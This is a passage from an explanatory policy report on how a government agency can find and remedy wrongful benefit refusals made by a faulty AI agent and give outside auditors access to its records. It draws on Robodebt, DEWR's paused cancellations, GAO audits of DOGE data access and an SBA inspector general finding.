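Suppose the January update caused the fault and the agency discovered it in October. The claim records show which version of the agent handled each file, so the agency can list the 15,000 people it refused during those nine months. It reruns their files on the old version, which gives a different recommendation in, say, 1,800 cases. Specialists reread those at three hours each, which takes 5,400 hours, or a year's work for three to four officials.

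Both versions could have made the same mistake, so the specialists also check a random sample of 300 of the other 13,200 files. If all 300 are right, the error rate in the rest is probably below 1%, but that could still mean about 130 wrongful refusals. The agency should write to everyone in this group and offer a free review.

When the agency finds that it wrongly refused a benefit, it should change the decision and pay the missing amount with interest, without waiting for an appeal. It should not ask the claimant to prove the agency's error. People may still have to claim for other losses, such as those from an eviction, because the agency has no record of them. Compensation should not reduce someone's later benefits. The Australian government is changing the law to ensure this for Robodebt payments, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt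 from tax*.

DEWR was slower. In August 2026, two years after pausing the cancellations, it was still working to identify people who might have suffered harm and had not yet invited claims under its planned compensation process. The Ombudsman had recommended that DEWR consider remedies for large groups as well as case-by-case payments.

DEWR planned a more careful restart. *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) promised that payment reductions and cancellations would not resume until the department could clearly demonstrate that the process was lawful, and that people would consider each job seeker's circumstances. The department planned to restart two functions on 26 October 2026 and the rest in stages into early 2027. The disability agency could similarly restart with a few hundred claims and check them all before expanding.

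### Outside auditors need access

An agency may miss or hide its own failures, so someone outside it must be able to get its records and check them. In September 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on whether six federal agencies had protected their data when they gave access to teams from DOGE, the government's cost-cutting unit. The audit concerned people's access to data, not an AI agent's, but an auditor of an agent would need similar records of permissions and use.

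GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) found that four agencies had given DOGE teams access to more than 23 systems, some containing sensitive personal information. After an 18-month audit, GAO could not determine how much access the teams had because the agencies had not supplied all the necessary information. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond when asked which systems the teams could use. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate. The missing records don't prove that anyone misused the data, but without them Congress can't rule it out.

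GAO learned more at the Treasury because it had better access. In April 2026, it reported that a DOGE team member had sent payment information to another agency's team without encrypting it or getting approval (GAO). GAO could not fix the problem itself, so it made six recommendations to the part of the Treasury that handles payments, which had implemented none of them by September.

An inspector general, who works inside an agency but investigates it independently, can sometimes find what outsiders miss. The SBA's inspector general found that the agency's public list of AI uses omitted a pilot for detecting loan fraud. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that managers considered the pilot not high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent, and that the inspector general disagreed. This was almost six months after the April deadline for high-impact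 systems to comply with federal rules. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman and stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information. It also asked the government to consider a body that could audit automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. But a duty to help an investigation does little if nobody outside the agency knows there is something to investigate. DEWR first briefed the Ombudsman about the unlawful cancellations in November 2024, more than four months after pausing them.

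The invented agency should therefore give its auditor access before launch. The auditor needs to be able to choose claim files at random, see the operating logs and the test results for every version, and rerun the agent without asking the supplier. Medical files are sensitive, so the auditor could read them on the agency's secure computers and keep only anonymous findings. If the agency can't produce the records for a chosen claim within 20 working days, the auditor should report that to Parliament, and the director should suspend the agent until the agency can produce them.
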